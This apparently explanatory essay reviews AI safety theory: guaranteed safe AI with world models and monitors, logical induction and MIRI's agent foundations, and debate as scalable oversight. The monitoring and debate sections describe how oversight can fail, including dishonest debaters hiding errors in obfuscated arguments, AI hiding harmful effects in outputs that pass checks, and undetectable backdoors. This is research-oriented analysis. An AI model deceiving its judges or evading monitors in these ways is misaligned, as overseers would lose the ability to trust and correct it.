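*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving AI systems safe under assumptions that other people can inspect. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters for the specification.

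For example, suppose an AI system controls the heater in a chemical store, and the specification requires the temperature to stay at or below 50 degrees for the next ten minutes. The world model assumes that the store starts between 18 and 20 degrees and that the heater, when on, warms it by 1 to 3 degrees a minute. The temperature can then reach at most 20 + 10 × 3 = 50 degrees, so the verifier can approve anything the AI system might do with the heater in that time without knowing how the system reaches its decisions.

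Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that tests alone can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a backdoor in a model, and testers would find it practically impossible to detect without knowing what triggers it. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of passing the same test. The result also applies only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers might behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

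AI safety has been compared with bridge building, where theory made a dangerous technology safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. However, the engineers who developed that theory could learn from many collapsed bridges, and nobody wants to learn about advanced AI from repeated failures.

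### Can anyone trust the world model?

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that its proofs rely on a world model that may be inaccurate. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by Nora Ammann, one of the 2024 paper's co-authors, quotes Andrew Dickson's argument that any guarantees would apply to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, not to the world itself. His example was the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that the software would keep working if a transistor was defective.

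Ammann accepted that no model is perfect, but argued that a model doesn't have to be exact to support a guarantee. If the heater warms the store by 2.2 degrees a minute, the world model could not have predicted that exact figure, but the guarantee still holds because the figure lies within the model's range. Researchers in formal verification call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps for some things that can't. The model also doesn't need complete information about the starting conditions, which was another of Dickson's concerns, because a starting range of 18 to 20 degrees is enough.

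A more cautious world model is easier to trust, but it makes useful results harder to prove. If the model allows for a faulty heater that warms the store by 10 degrees a minute, the highest possible temperature is 120 degrees and the verifier can't approve the plan. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build models that were both sound and useful, or verify nontrivial safety properties. The heater model is both sound and useful, so the criticism is too strong as a general claim, but it is much more convincing for systems that people understand less well.

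One proposed use of formal verification is to check that a DNA synthesis machine won't produce anything harmful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that modelling biology well enough to do this was far beyond the state of the art. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has trillions of more complicated cells. A designer could avoid much of this modelling by allowing only sequences already known to be harmless, but the machine would then refuse to make most of the new sequences that researchers want.

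The safety specification can also be wrong. A limit on temperature doesn't prevent a leak of poisonous fumes. Dalrymple and his co-authors consider a broader rule, that an AI system should never do anything that could plausibly harm a person. They acknowledge that both harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that every specification misses the same danger.

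### Checking the model while the system runs

Ammann's other line of defence is to monitor the system after deployment. If observations don't match the world model, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. If the store warms by 5 degrees in the first minute, for example, the world model must be wrong, and there is still time to turn the heater off.

Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring helps when that model is wrong. The critic who found the guarantees laughable thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless" for anyone who really had a guarantee. But suppose there is a 95% chance that the guarantee's assumptions hold, and the monitor prevents harm in 80% of the cases where they don't. The chance of safety is then at least 99%. If the assumptions have only a 50% chance of holding, the same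 monitor raises the minimum chance of safety from 50% to 90%.

These figures depend on the monitor noticing the problem in time and the backup controller working. Those are reasonable assumptions for a heater, but a synthetic virus might show no sign of danger until it had escaped. An intelligent AI system might also hide harmful effects in outputs that pass the checks, which is another objection Ammann lists.

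Guarantees that cover shorter periods can be easier to get. An AI system could have permission to act for only a few minutes at a time, and shut down or hand over control unless the verifier approved its next plan. Ammann also describes an arrangement in which the verifier only has to show that the backup controller could recover from any state the AI system might reach in the next few steps, rather than that the system will always behave safely. She agreed that how far ahead a verifier could check was an open question, and that the right period would depend on the use.

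She also argued that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit. People who rely on tests, for example, assume that the system will face similar situations after release, even if they never write this down. When an assumption is written down, critics know what to look for and engineers know what to measure, although the assumption is no more likely to be true.

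### What people can verify today

Engineers already use formal verification for software and computer chips. Ammann lists passenger aviation, railways and self-driving vehicles as present or near-future uses for guaranteed safe AI. But the existing proofs for self-driving cars concern particular components and simplified models of the road, and do not guarantee that the cars won't crash.

Another of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball, but three extra springs in the simulation approximated it well enough for the robot to play. Ammann noted that this approximation has no certified limit on its error, which a verifier would need in order to give a guarantee.

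Software security is a more promising area because engineers can describe a program exactly. A commenter who agreed with much of the criticism of Ammann's reply still thought this part of the plan was worth keeping, especially since AI systems could help with it. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supported using AI to write verified software, but said it was not a substitute for working on AI safety. Protecting a computer from attackers does not give the AI system running on it the right goals.

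In early 2025, less than a year after the paper appeared, one defender of the approach admitted that it did not yet have compelling demonstrations, and pointed to projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, as the real tests. AI systems have since become much better at finding proofs, as OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts showed in 2026. This helps with the verifier but less with the world model, because checking the assumptions about the heater requires measuring the temperature, which a proof assistant can't do.

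## Can theory be useful if it yields no usable algorithm?

Some theorists describe an ideal reasoner that they don't expect anyone to build, whereas people who work on guaranteed safe AI hope to prove things about particular machines. The best-known result about ideal reasoners is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, which helped MIRI win its 2017 grant. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls its own method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". If that is right, the method's value depends on what it helps people understand.

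### The odds on a distant digit

Logical induction, like *Inductive Coherence* before it, deals with logical uncertainty, such as a person's uncertainty about the 87,653rd digit of pi before they calculate it. Thinking for long enough will resolve this uncertainty, unlike uncertainty about how a coin will land.

Ordinary probability theory can't describe uncertainty about the digit. Under its rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, then implies, in the logician's sense, that the digit is a 7. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be equally certain that the digit is a 7.

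A common argument for obeying the rules of probability has the same flaw. Someone whose betting odds break the rules can accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also take money from anyone who hasn't, so the only complete protection is to know all of mathematics. Garrabrant and his co-authors required protection only against bookmakers with limited time to calculate.

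### Beliefs as prices

A hypothetical market trades shares in mathematical statements. Each share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. The market sets new prices every day, while mathematicians slowly add theorems to an official list. The traders are computer programs, each with a limit on its calculation time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, such as the square or the cube.

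A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and its proof reaches the list on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk. After 100 days it has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and it can keep gaining 50 cents a day forever.

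The logical induction criterion is that no trader of this limited kind can exploit the market. A series of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

Traders can make money without knowing which statements are true. Suppose mathematicians have proved that at least one of A and B is true, but can't prove either one. Ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10. A market that kept offering these prices would fail the criterion.

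Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can produce prices that meet the logical induction criterion. Each day, the program admits one more trader from a list of all traders with limited computing time. It caps each trader's losses and combines their orders into one giant trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. Then it searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain almost nothing. The permitted gain shrinks fast enough each day to keep the total below a fixed amount, so the giant trader can't exploit the market. If any trader on the list could exploit it, the giant trader could too, so none of them can.

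This seems to fail for a statement such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". Traders should buy if the price is below 50 cents, because the statement is then true, and sell otherwise, because it is false. If a trader switches suddenly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there is no price at which it does neither. "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al.) therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that there is always a price between buying and selling at which the trader does nothing. Over time, the prices of such statements approach 50 cents.

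### What the theorems promise

The criterion has many consequences, and the proofs usually work by describing a trader that would get rich if the consequence were false. For example, the price of each statement must eventually settle. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, making 20 cents each time with only 40 cents at risk. The prices the market settles on also obey all the rules of probability.

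Other results concern patterns that nobody has proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. On day n, the market trades shares in the claim that the program's output for input n is 0, 1 or 2. The price of that day's claim approaches $1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n would take far longer than n days. Garrabrant and his co-authors compared this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

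The digits of pi give a similar result. Suppose that on day n the market trades shares in the claim that the 10^n-th digit is a 7, and that no limited trader can predict these digits better than chance. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could keep selling shares, pay out $1 on about one in ten, and make an average profit of 20 cents per share. The price therefore approaches 10 cents.

Garrabrant and his co-authors listed 17 properties people had wanted from a reasoner with limited time. They designed their method to have two of them: a computer can run it, and limited traders can't exploit it. Ten more followed from these two. One of the remaining five is that a reasoner should become certain of a general law after seeing every example of it. Earlier work had shown that no computable method can have this property along with some of the others, so no method can have all 17.

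These results are asymptotic, so they describe what happens eventually but guarantee nothing about any particular day. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with nonsense, the new series would still meet the criterion. A user who stops on day 1,000 therefore has no guarantee about the prices they see. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers made much the same objection to *Inductive Coherence*.

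More work can't remove this limit completely. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any level below $1, a deadline by which the statement's price would pass that level if the statement were provable. The price of an unprovable statement settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of its deadlines. A program could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline. No program can do this for every statement, so no program can calculate the deadlines. Garrabrant and his co-authors left open whether useful deadlines exist for narrower kinds of statement.

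"Logical Induction" also says that its method wastes computing power and can't focus on the questions that matter for a decision. It compares the method with Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method from the 1960s that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but its recipe of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is common in machine learning. The paper expresses the hope that logical induction will supply a similar recipe for reasoning about mathematics and programs. However, the resemblance between practical methods and Solomonoff's doesn't show that engineers got them from his theory.

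### Becoming less confused

MIRI defends work like this as deconfusion, which Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, described as being able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was his own idea of infinity at age ten. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. By twenty he no longer made this mistake, because he had learned concepts developed by Georg Cantor and later mathematicians.

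Deconfusion doesn't require anyone to run an algorithm, and it can spread to people who could never have done the original work. Soares claimed only that logical induction gives "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics. It arguably does more, by showing that a reasoner can break the rules of probability every day and still avoid unlimited losses to limited opponents. It also shows that a reasoner's probabilities for statements about its own beliefs can become accurate without contradiction, as long as traders can't react to arbitrarily small differences in price. Someone who understands these results won't assume that either is impossible.

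The connection with AI safety is less direct and depends largely on Soares's 2016 argument that a rule of thumb will probably fail where the ideal method behind it fails. Soares added that the paradoxes of self-reference also affect systems that aren't based on logic. For example, no rule of thumb can help an AI system correctly predict what a program will do if the program reads the prediction and then does the opposite.

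This shows that some failures are unavoidable, but not that they matter in practice. One of Soares's examples of successful deconfusion is Augustin-Louis Cauchy's work in the 1820s to give calculus sound foundations. By then, people had been using calculus successfully for about 150 years with an incoherent idea of infinitely small quantities. But they could often check their answers against the movements of the planets and correct a bad method before it did much harm. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for AI systems whose first serious mistake could be irreversible.

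It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone has become less confused. Soares conceded that people had to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few concrete demonstrations to support them. Two years earlier, he had hoped this would get easier as the institute built up a record of solving its problems or failing to. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives part of that record. For 2016, MIRI had expected significant progress on how AI systems can learn values and tolerate errors, and little on how they can reason about their successors, but the opposite happened. MIRI pointed out that its new categories combined these topics and so made its forecasts look better than they had been. This was unusually candid, but the institute had still failed to predict where its own insights would come from.

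### Testing the precedents

Defenders of early theory often mention Alan Turing, who described a universal computer in 1936, and Claude Shannon, who published a paper on computer chess in 1950. Soares referred critics to an essay by MIRI (2015) for clearer examples of the kind of basic theory he meant, naming Shannon, Turing and Thomas Bayes. Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines is another example, because it applies to a perfect engine that nobody can build.

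| Theory | What already existed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Carnot on heat engines, 1824 | Steam engines, in use for more than a century | Thermodynamics around 1850, then Diesel's engine in the 1890s |
| Turing on computation, 1936 | Babbage's designs and commercial calculating machines | Electronic computers that stored their own programs, by the late 1940s |
| Shannon on chess, 1950 | The first of those computers | Programs that played full games by the late 1950s, and a win over the world champion in 1997 |

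Carnot's work supports the idea that an unattainable ideal can be useful. He showed that the temperatures an engine works between limit its efficiency, whatever its design. But engineers had built steam engines for generations without his theory, so he had real engines to reason about. He also relied on the mistaken idea that heat is a fluid, which shows that a theory's results can hold even when some of its assumptions are false.

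Turing's work is a better example of theory coming before the technology, although he was trying to answer a question about logic. He could also base his definition of computation on something people already understood well, a person following rules with pencil and paper. Agent foundations researchers are still looking for an equally good definition of agency.

Shannon's chess paper describes both an ideal method and a practical one, though it is often presented as a solution for a computer with unlimited power. A perfect player could examine every possible continuation to the end of the game, but Shannon estimated that there were around 10^120 of them. He also explained how a real machine could look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions, which programmers could soon try. Nobody has found a similarly quick way to turn logical induction into a working system.

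Soares also gave the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who turned hundreds of pages of Michael Faraday's notes into a few equations. Maxwell's mathematics made Faraday's intuitions much easier to pass on. But Faraday had spent years experimenting with magnets and wires, so Maxwell's theory organised evidence he had already collected.

A list of famous successes also can't show how often theory succeeds. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted whirlpools in an invisible fluid filling space. The idea was elegant, and several leading physicists worked on it for about two decades. The theory was wrong, but the work helped start the mathematical study of knots. Anyone judging in 1875 by the quality of the mathematics might well have ranked it above theories that turned out to be true.

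### Dewey's objection

In 2017, Dewey published an assessment of MIRI's work on what it called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. He and others had first spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for the research. Dewey accepted much of the case for it, agreeing that advanced AI would have a huge impact, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory. He also thought that basic science had an outstanding record of finding important truths nobody could have predicted.

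Dewey's main objection was that he couldn't find a case where anyone had used a complete description of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided the problem. The obvious candidates, Solomonoff induction and AIXI, had been around for years. AIXI is an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions and picks the best action. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI had inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

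He gave three further reasons for doubt. Researchers who had tried to describe modern machine learning in these terms had generally learned less than people using experiments or other kinds of theory. Practical approximations might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. And even if a neural network could in theory count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, knowing this might not help anyone understand how the network works or when it will fail.

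Dewey estimated a chance of about 25% that MIRI's theory would apply to advanced AI. After accounting for how few AI researchers supported it, he gave a mature version about a 20% chance of helping significantly if there were little other safety research. But he expected other research, and he favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought this approach might need only a rough understanding of human wishes, because a system that was roughly right would ask questions and accept corrections. If it worked, MIRI's theory would add little, so his final estimate was around 10%.

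These were rough judgements, and Dewey put question marks after some of the figures. He acknowledged that the lack of successful examples might only mean that too few people had tried. He thought some failures in early AI systems would probably reveal a need for deeper theory early enough to act on, but the most dangerous failures might appear only once a system was very capable. Even at a 10% chance, he wanted to fund some of the work, since few others would. He thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether he was wrong.

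Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test, because it mostly combined ideas that researchers were already using. He thought a better comparison was Bayes' theorem, which gives people in machine learning a principled reason to prefer some methods to others. The criticism is fair, but it makes the theory's value harder to measure, because a theorem may influence how thousands of people think without ever being credited with a particular repair.

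Soares also compared early mistakes in AI with a 1970s decision about the programming language C. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, and this still causes security problems. The example shows that a small choice can cause harm for decades. However, programmers already knew they could store the length, and a complete theory of computation had existed since Turing without preventing the mistake.

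The AI systems built since then look more like Dewey's alternative than MIRI's ideal. Language models learn from human writing and then from people's ratings of their answers. But companies also train recent models by rewarding correct final answers, which doesn't require people to approve of each step in the reasoning. Dewey's case for expecting human-like reasoning to be safe applies less well to models trained this way.

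### Momentum or fitness?

Dewey doubted whether the theory would apply to real AI systems. The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether a neat theory of intelligence exists. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation. Biologists also need the concept of evolutionary fitness, but nobody can write a simple equation that gives an animal's fitness from its basic traits, because fitness depends on almost everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, and he called the opposite view "realism about rationality". According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, he introduced the phrase in September 2018, and people still disagree about what exactly is in dispute.

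He pointed out that human brains are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest thing to them so far. He later said that the core question was how much we could learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems we are worried about. Logical induction is a clear example of the problem, since its theorems are about a limit that no real system reaches.

Several people objected to the comparison with fitness. One noted that biologists study evolution mathematically and that fitness has a standard definition, based on the expected number of descendants. Another argued that a full explanation of how birds fly would be extremely complicated, but that engineers used a much simpler theory of flight to build machines that fly faster than birds. By the same reasoning, a simple theory could help people design an understandable AI system even if it couldn't explain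 a brain. This is a good reply if people can choose which kind of AI to build, but a weaker one if they need to understand a neural network that already exists.

Another commenter gave the example of early astronomers, some of whom believe that planets must move in circles, while others believe that nature is too irregular for any simple law. The first group is wrong, but its successors are the ones who discover how planets move. Ngo answered that the story would go differently if the question were what makes people happy or which start-ups succeed, because on those questions people who experiment can make progress while theorists write elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications. Neither example shows whether intelligence is more like planetary motion or more like happiness and start-up success.

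Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, denied that his work depended on realism about rationality. A critic suggested that MIRI's approach required three other beliefs: that researchers could learn more about ideal agents, that this would help them build AI systems they understood better, and that they could do it in time. Demski thought they disagreed mainly about whether there was enough time and how hopeless the current methods were. Working on a theory with a small chance of success makes much more sense for someone who thinks those methods are almost certain to fail than for someone who expects them to work fairly well.

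Ngo has since changed his mind "dramatically" and now holds something close to the view he criticised. He also thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. His 2018 essay therefore no longer reflects his opinion, though his change of mind isn't evidence that a theory of intelligence will work.

### What became of the programme

MIRI (2017) had already announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. The new projects involved writing software to test ideas, and one aim was to find a transparent alternative to the way neural networks learn. Soares said that this work was still meant to reduce confusion and that nobody at the institute expected it to end soon. MIRI also decided to keep its results private by default, which partly undid one of deconfusion's main advantages, that understanding can spread to other people.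 For instance, Soares mentioned that he had solved an old problem about agents that build their successors, and said that a paper would appear soon, "or, at least, eventually".

At the end of 2020, MIRI said that these new directions had largely failed, because neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main focus. In 2024 it gave priority to policy and public communication, and its agent foundations team left. Its leaders had become very pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time, so the change tells us more about how much time they thought was left than about the quality of the theorems. Even so, the institute that had argued hardest for this research no longer thought it was the best use of its money.

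Smaller groups and individuals have carried on, including Altair and Wyeth, who were both working on agent foundations in 2025. Kosoy, whose draft was among the work reviewed in 2016, has developed a separate programme based on learning theory, the mathematics of how well a program can learn from limited data. This is promising because results in learning theory often specify how much data is enough, which the theorems on logical induction leave out.

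Logical induction has also led to more theory. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to decisions. They considered an agent that repeatedly faces choices, such as bets on remote digits of pi. Roughly, the agent must keep testing every strategy that a program with limited computing resources could generate, and follow the ones that earn the rewards predicted for them. Like the results on logical induction, theirs are asymptotic.

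Logical induction's nearest link to current AI models is through research on a related question, how to make a reasonable estimate from an incomplete mathematical argument. Christiano, who had reviewed logical induction for Open Philanthropy, later founded the Alignment Research Center, where he and his colleagues studied this question. In 2024, two researchers there, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, tried to estimate how often small language models would produce extremely rare outputs, which they could do without a logical inductor. Their methods based on the models' internal activity beat simple random sampling, but a more targeted kind of sampling did better still.

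There is no clear public example of an engineer using logical induction to find or fix a fault in a working AI system, so this part of the field still has no good answer to Dewey's 2017 challenge. Agent foundations has had more influence through its vocabulary. Anthropic discusses "corrigibility", a term that entered AI safety with the 2015 paper on the shutdown button, in its published account of how its Claude models should behave. But the company uses entirely different methods to train its models to accept correction, without the utility functions or theorems.

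## How can a theory that proposes a safety method be tested?

Some safety theory starts from a method that people can try, unlike logical induction, which gives engineers nothing to build. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge and training rewards whichever one the judge declares the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Researchers have since found a serious problem with the theory, proposed two ways around it, and tested some of the theory's assumptions on people and language models.

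### One path through a million claims

Suppose an AI system called Alice claims that there are 82,026 prime numbers below 1,048,576. The true figure is 82,025. The judge can add and can tell whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check a million numbers. So Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her two figures don't add up to her total, she loses at once. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, and her opponent Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then has to split that half in two and give a figure for each part, and so on. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge can see that Alice's claim about it is false.

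Alice's possible claims form a tree with about a million leaves, but the judge follows one 20-step path and inspects one leaf. The judge can ignore the other leaves because Bob wants to win and will choose the path to a mistake if there is one. If Alice tells the truth, there is no mistake to find, and Bob loses whichever path he chooses.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their judge is a polynomial-time program, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters always make the best possible move, this judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge that only checks one system's answer can only handle problems whose solutions come with a short proof.

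In "AI safety via debate", Irving, Christiano and Amodei called their theorem an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they thought people would have to test.

Their first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a program that had learned to recognise digits from a few pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could pick whichever wrong digit worked best. This fell to 74.4% if the liar could switch to a different wrong digit during the game.

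The debaters searched for moves with full access to the judge, so they probably played close to optimally. The experiment showed that debate can make a fallible judge more accurate. But the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and no debate lasted more than six moves.

### A mistake that neither side can find

Bob can point to the wrong half only if he can work out which one it is. A computer can count the primes below a million in a fraction of a second, but no known method could count those below a 600-digit number. The 2018 theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and others noticed early on that real debaters might be unable to find the best move. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often exploit this limitation, even when the debaters were people.

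Barnes and Christiano tested debates, including some on physics questions, with human debaters and judges. At first, dishonest debaters could be evasive, or make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. New rules dealt with both tactics. One rule, for AI debaters, let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. But dishonest debaters could still build long arguments in which both sides knew there was a mistake but neither could find it. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution.

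They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has factors, but finding them is extremely hard. Suppose Alice claims it has none. She picks a number X and says there is no factor below X and none above it. Bob knows at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to know which. If he guesses, Alice splits the range again. Halving the range exposed her false count of primes, but here it helps her avoid being caught.

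A debater can do much the same in ordinary language. In Barnes and Christiano's method, the debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then assumes this claim and adds another. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. But the debater doesn't know which claims are false either, so an opponent can't find out from the debater.

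Checking a random step rarely helps the judge. If an argument has 1,048,576 steps and one is wrong, a single check has less than one chance in a million of finding it, and 10,000 checks have a chance of about 1%. A huge penalty for getting caught wouldn't solve the problem, because AI systems learn from what happens in training. With one check per debate, Alice would go through about a million debates, on average, before she was caught. The dishonest argument also looks nearly identical to an honest one of the same length, because almost all of its steps are correct.

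Random checks do work on arguments whose conclusions hold despite a few mistakes. If a conclusion can be false only when at least 1% of the steps are wrong, checking 300 random steps gives a 95% chance of finding an error when the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust debates about arguments that were either fairly small or robust in this way, but they believed that many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind.

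This did not refute the 2018 theorem, which openly assumed unlimited computing power, but it gave researchers a definite problem to solve, which agent foundations has rarely done. Debate is a set of rules that people can follow, so Barnes and Christiano could test it without an advanced AI system. Their example is also precise enough to check later proposals. When someone suggests new rules, a critic can ask what happens if Alice splits up the possible factors of RSA-2048.

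### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the earlier assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version of the method, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that one. Bob's work is roughly proportional to the length of the argument, and he can defeat a false argument even if Alice has unlimited computing power.

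Alice can no longer hide a mistake behind a claim such as "there is no factor below X", because she has to write out the calculations that support it. Doing this by trying every possible factor of RSA-2048 would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Honest debaters also have to write out their full arguments. An AI system that writes software, for example, would have to explain how every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. This requirement adds the assumption that such a complete argument exists and is short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may have a short way to reach an answer even when the version that people can check is far too long to produce.

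People also disagree, so another version of the method uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she says 75% of people would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close to 75%.

This version assumes that small errors don't build up over a long argument. If the probability of each human answer shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by no more than K points. If K stays the same for longer arguments, so does the number of human judgements. The paper's formula gives about 20 million judgements when K is 1, which is about 20 times the number of steps in a million-step argument. A tighter proof might reduce this number. The team also checked a version of the theorem with different constants in Lean.

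### Estimating where the mistake might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to the idea of exploring only a small part of a long argument. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob gives the probability that each part is true. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She then splits that part, and they repeat the process until they reach a question the judge can answer directly. Alice earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, so Bob no longer has to find Alice's errors.

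Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that the argument fails and still give each part a 90% chance of being true, because only one of the ten is false. Whichever part Alice picks, he is probably only 10 points off. If she splits that part into ten smaller ones, he is probably only about 1 point off, so she gains very little from a mistake that she can't find herself.

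Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument. If the conclusion needs all ten parts to be true, he can say that it fails while being only 10 percentage points off on each part. The theorem therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the parts can't change the conclusion much. The paper measures stability with a number, ρ. If Bob is wrong by one percentage point about each part, the conclusion changes by at most ρ points.

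For the argument with ten necessary parts, ρ is 10. Now suppose that 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. Fifty of the 200, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

Alice can lose even when she is right if she has no stable argument. When she is wrong, Bob can keep her score low whether or not her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for the method to be useful but not for it to be safe. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because one wrong step can ruin them, so the researchers suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate the rest.

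Stability matters more in deeper trees. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. If every claim depends on two necessary halves, ρ is 2, and a tree with 20 levels needs about a million debates, which is no better than checking leaves at random. If instead every claim rests on three true parts, any two of which would be enough, ρ is 1.5, and a tree with 13 levels and 1.6 million leaves needs only about 200 debates. The new method reduces the problem that Barnes and Christiano found, but it helps little with long chains of necessary steps.

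The proof also shows that a good enough Bob exists without showing how to train him. Its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, which nobody would have. The proof's upper limit on the computation Bob needs grows about eightfold with each extra part Alice splits a claim into, so she has to use only a few parts at a time.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Having people debate physics questions would not have revealed this error. Three of the six authors found it and corrected the definition in the July 2026 revision.

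### What the experiments tested

Researchers can't yet test debate on AI systems far more capable than people at everything, so they often give the debaters information that the judge lacks. In 2023 and 2024, teams led by Julian Michael, Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This supports the claim that an opponent makes lying harder. But this kind of consultancy is fairly easy to beat, because in half the cases the judge hears only the argument for the wrong answer.

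*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 that compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but success in all four games fell as the stronger system improved. Under the assumptions of the 2018 theorem, a wider gap would not affect the success rate, so at least one of those assumptions failed in the experiments.

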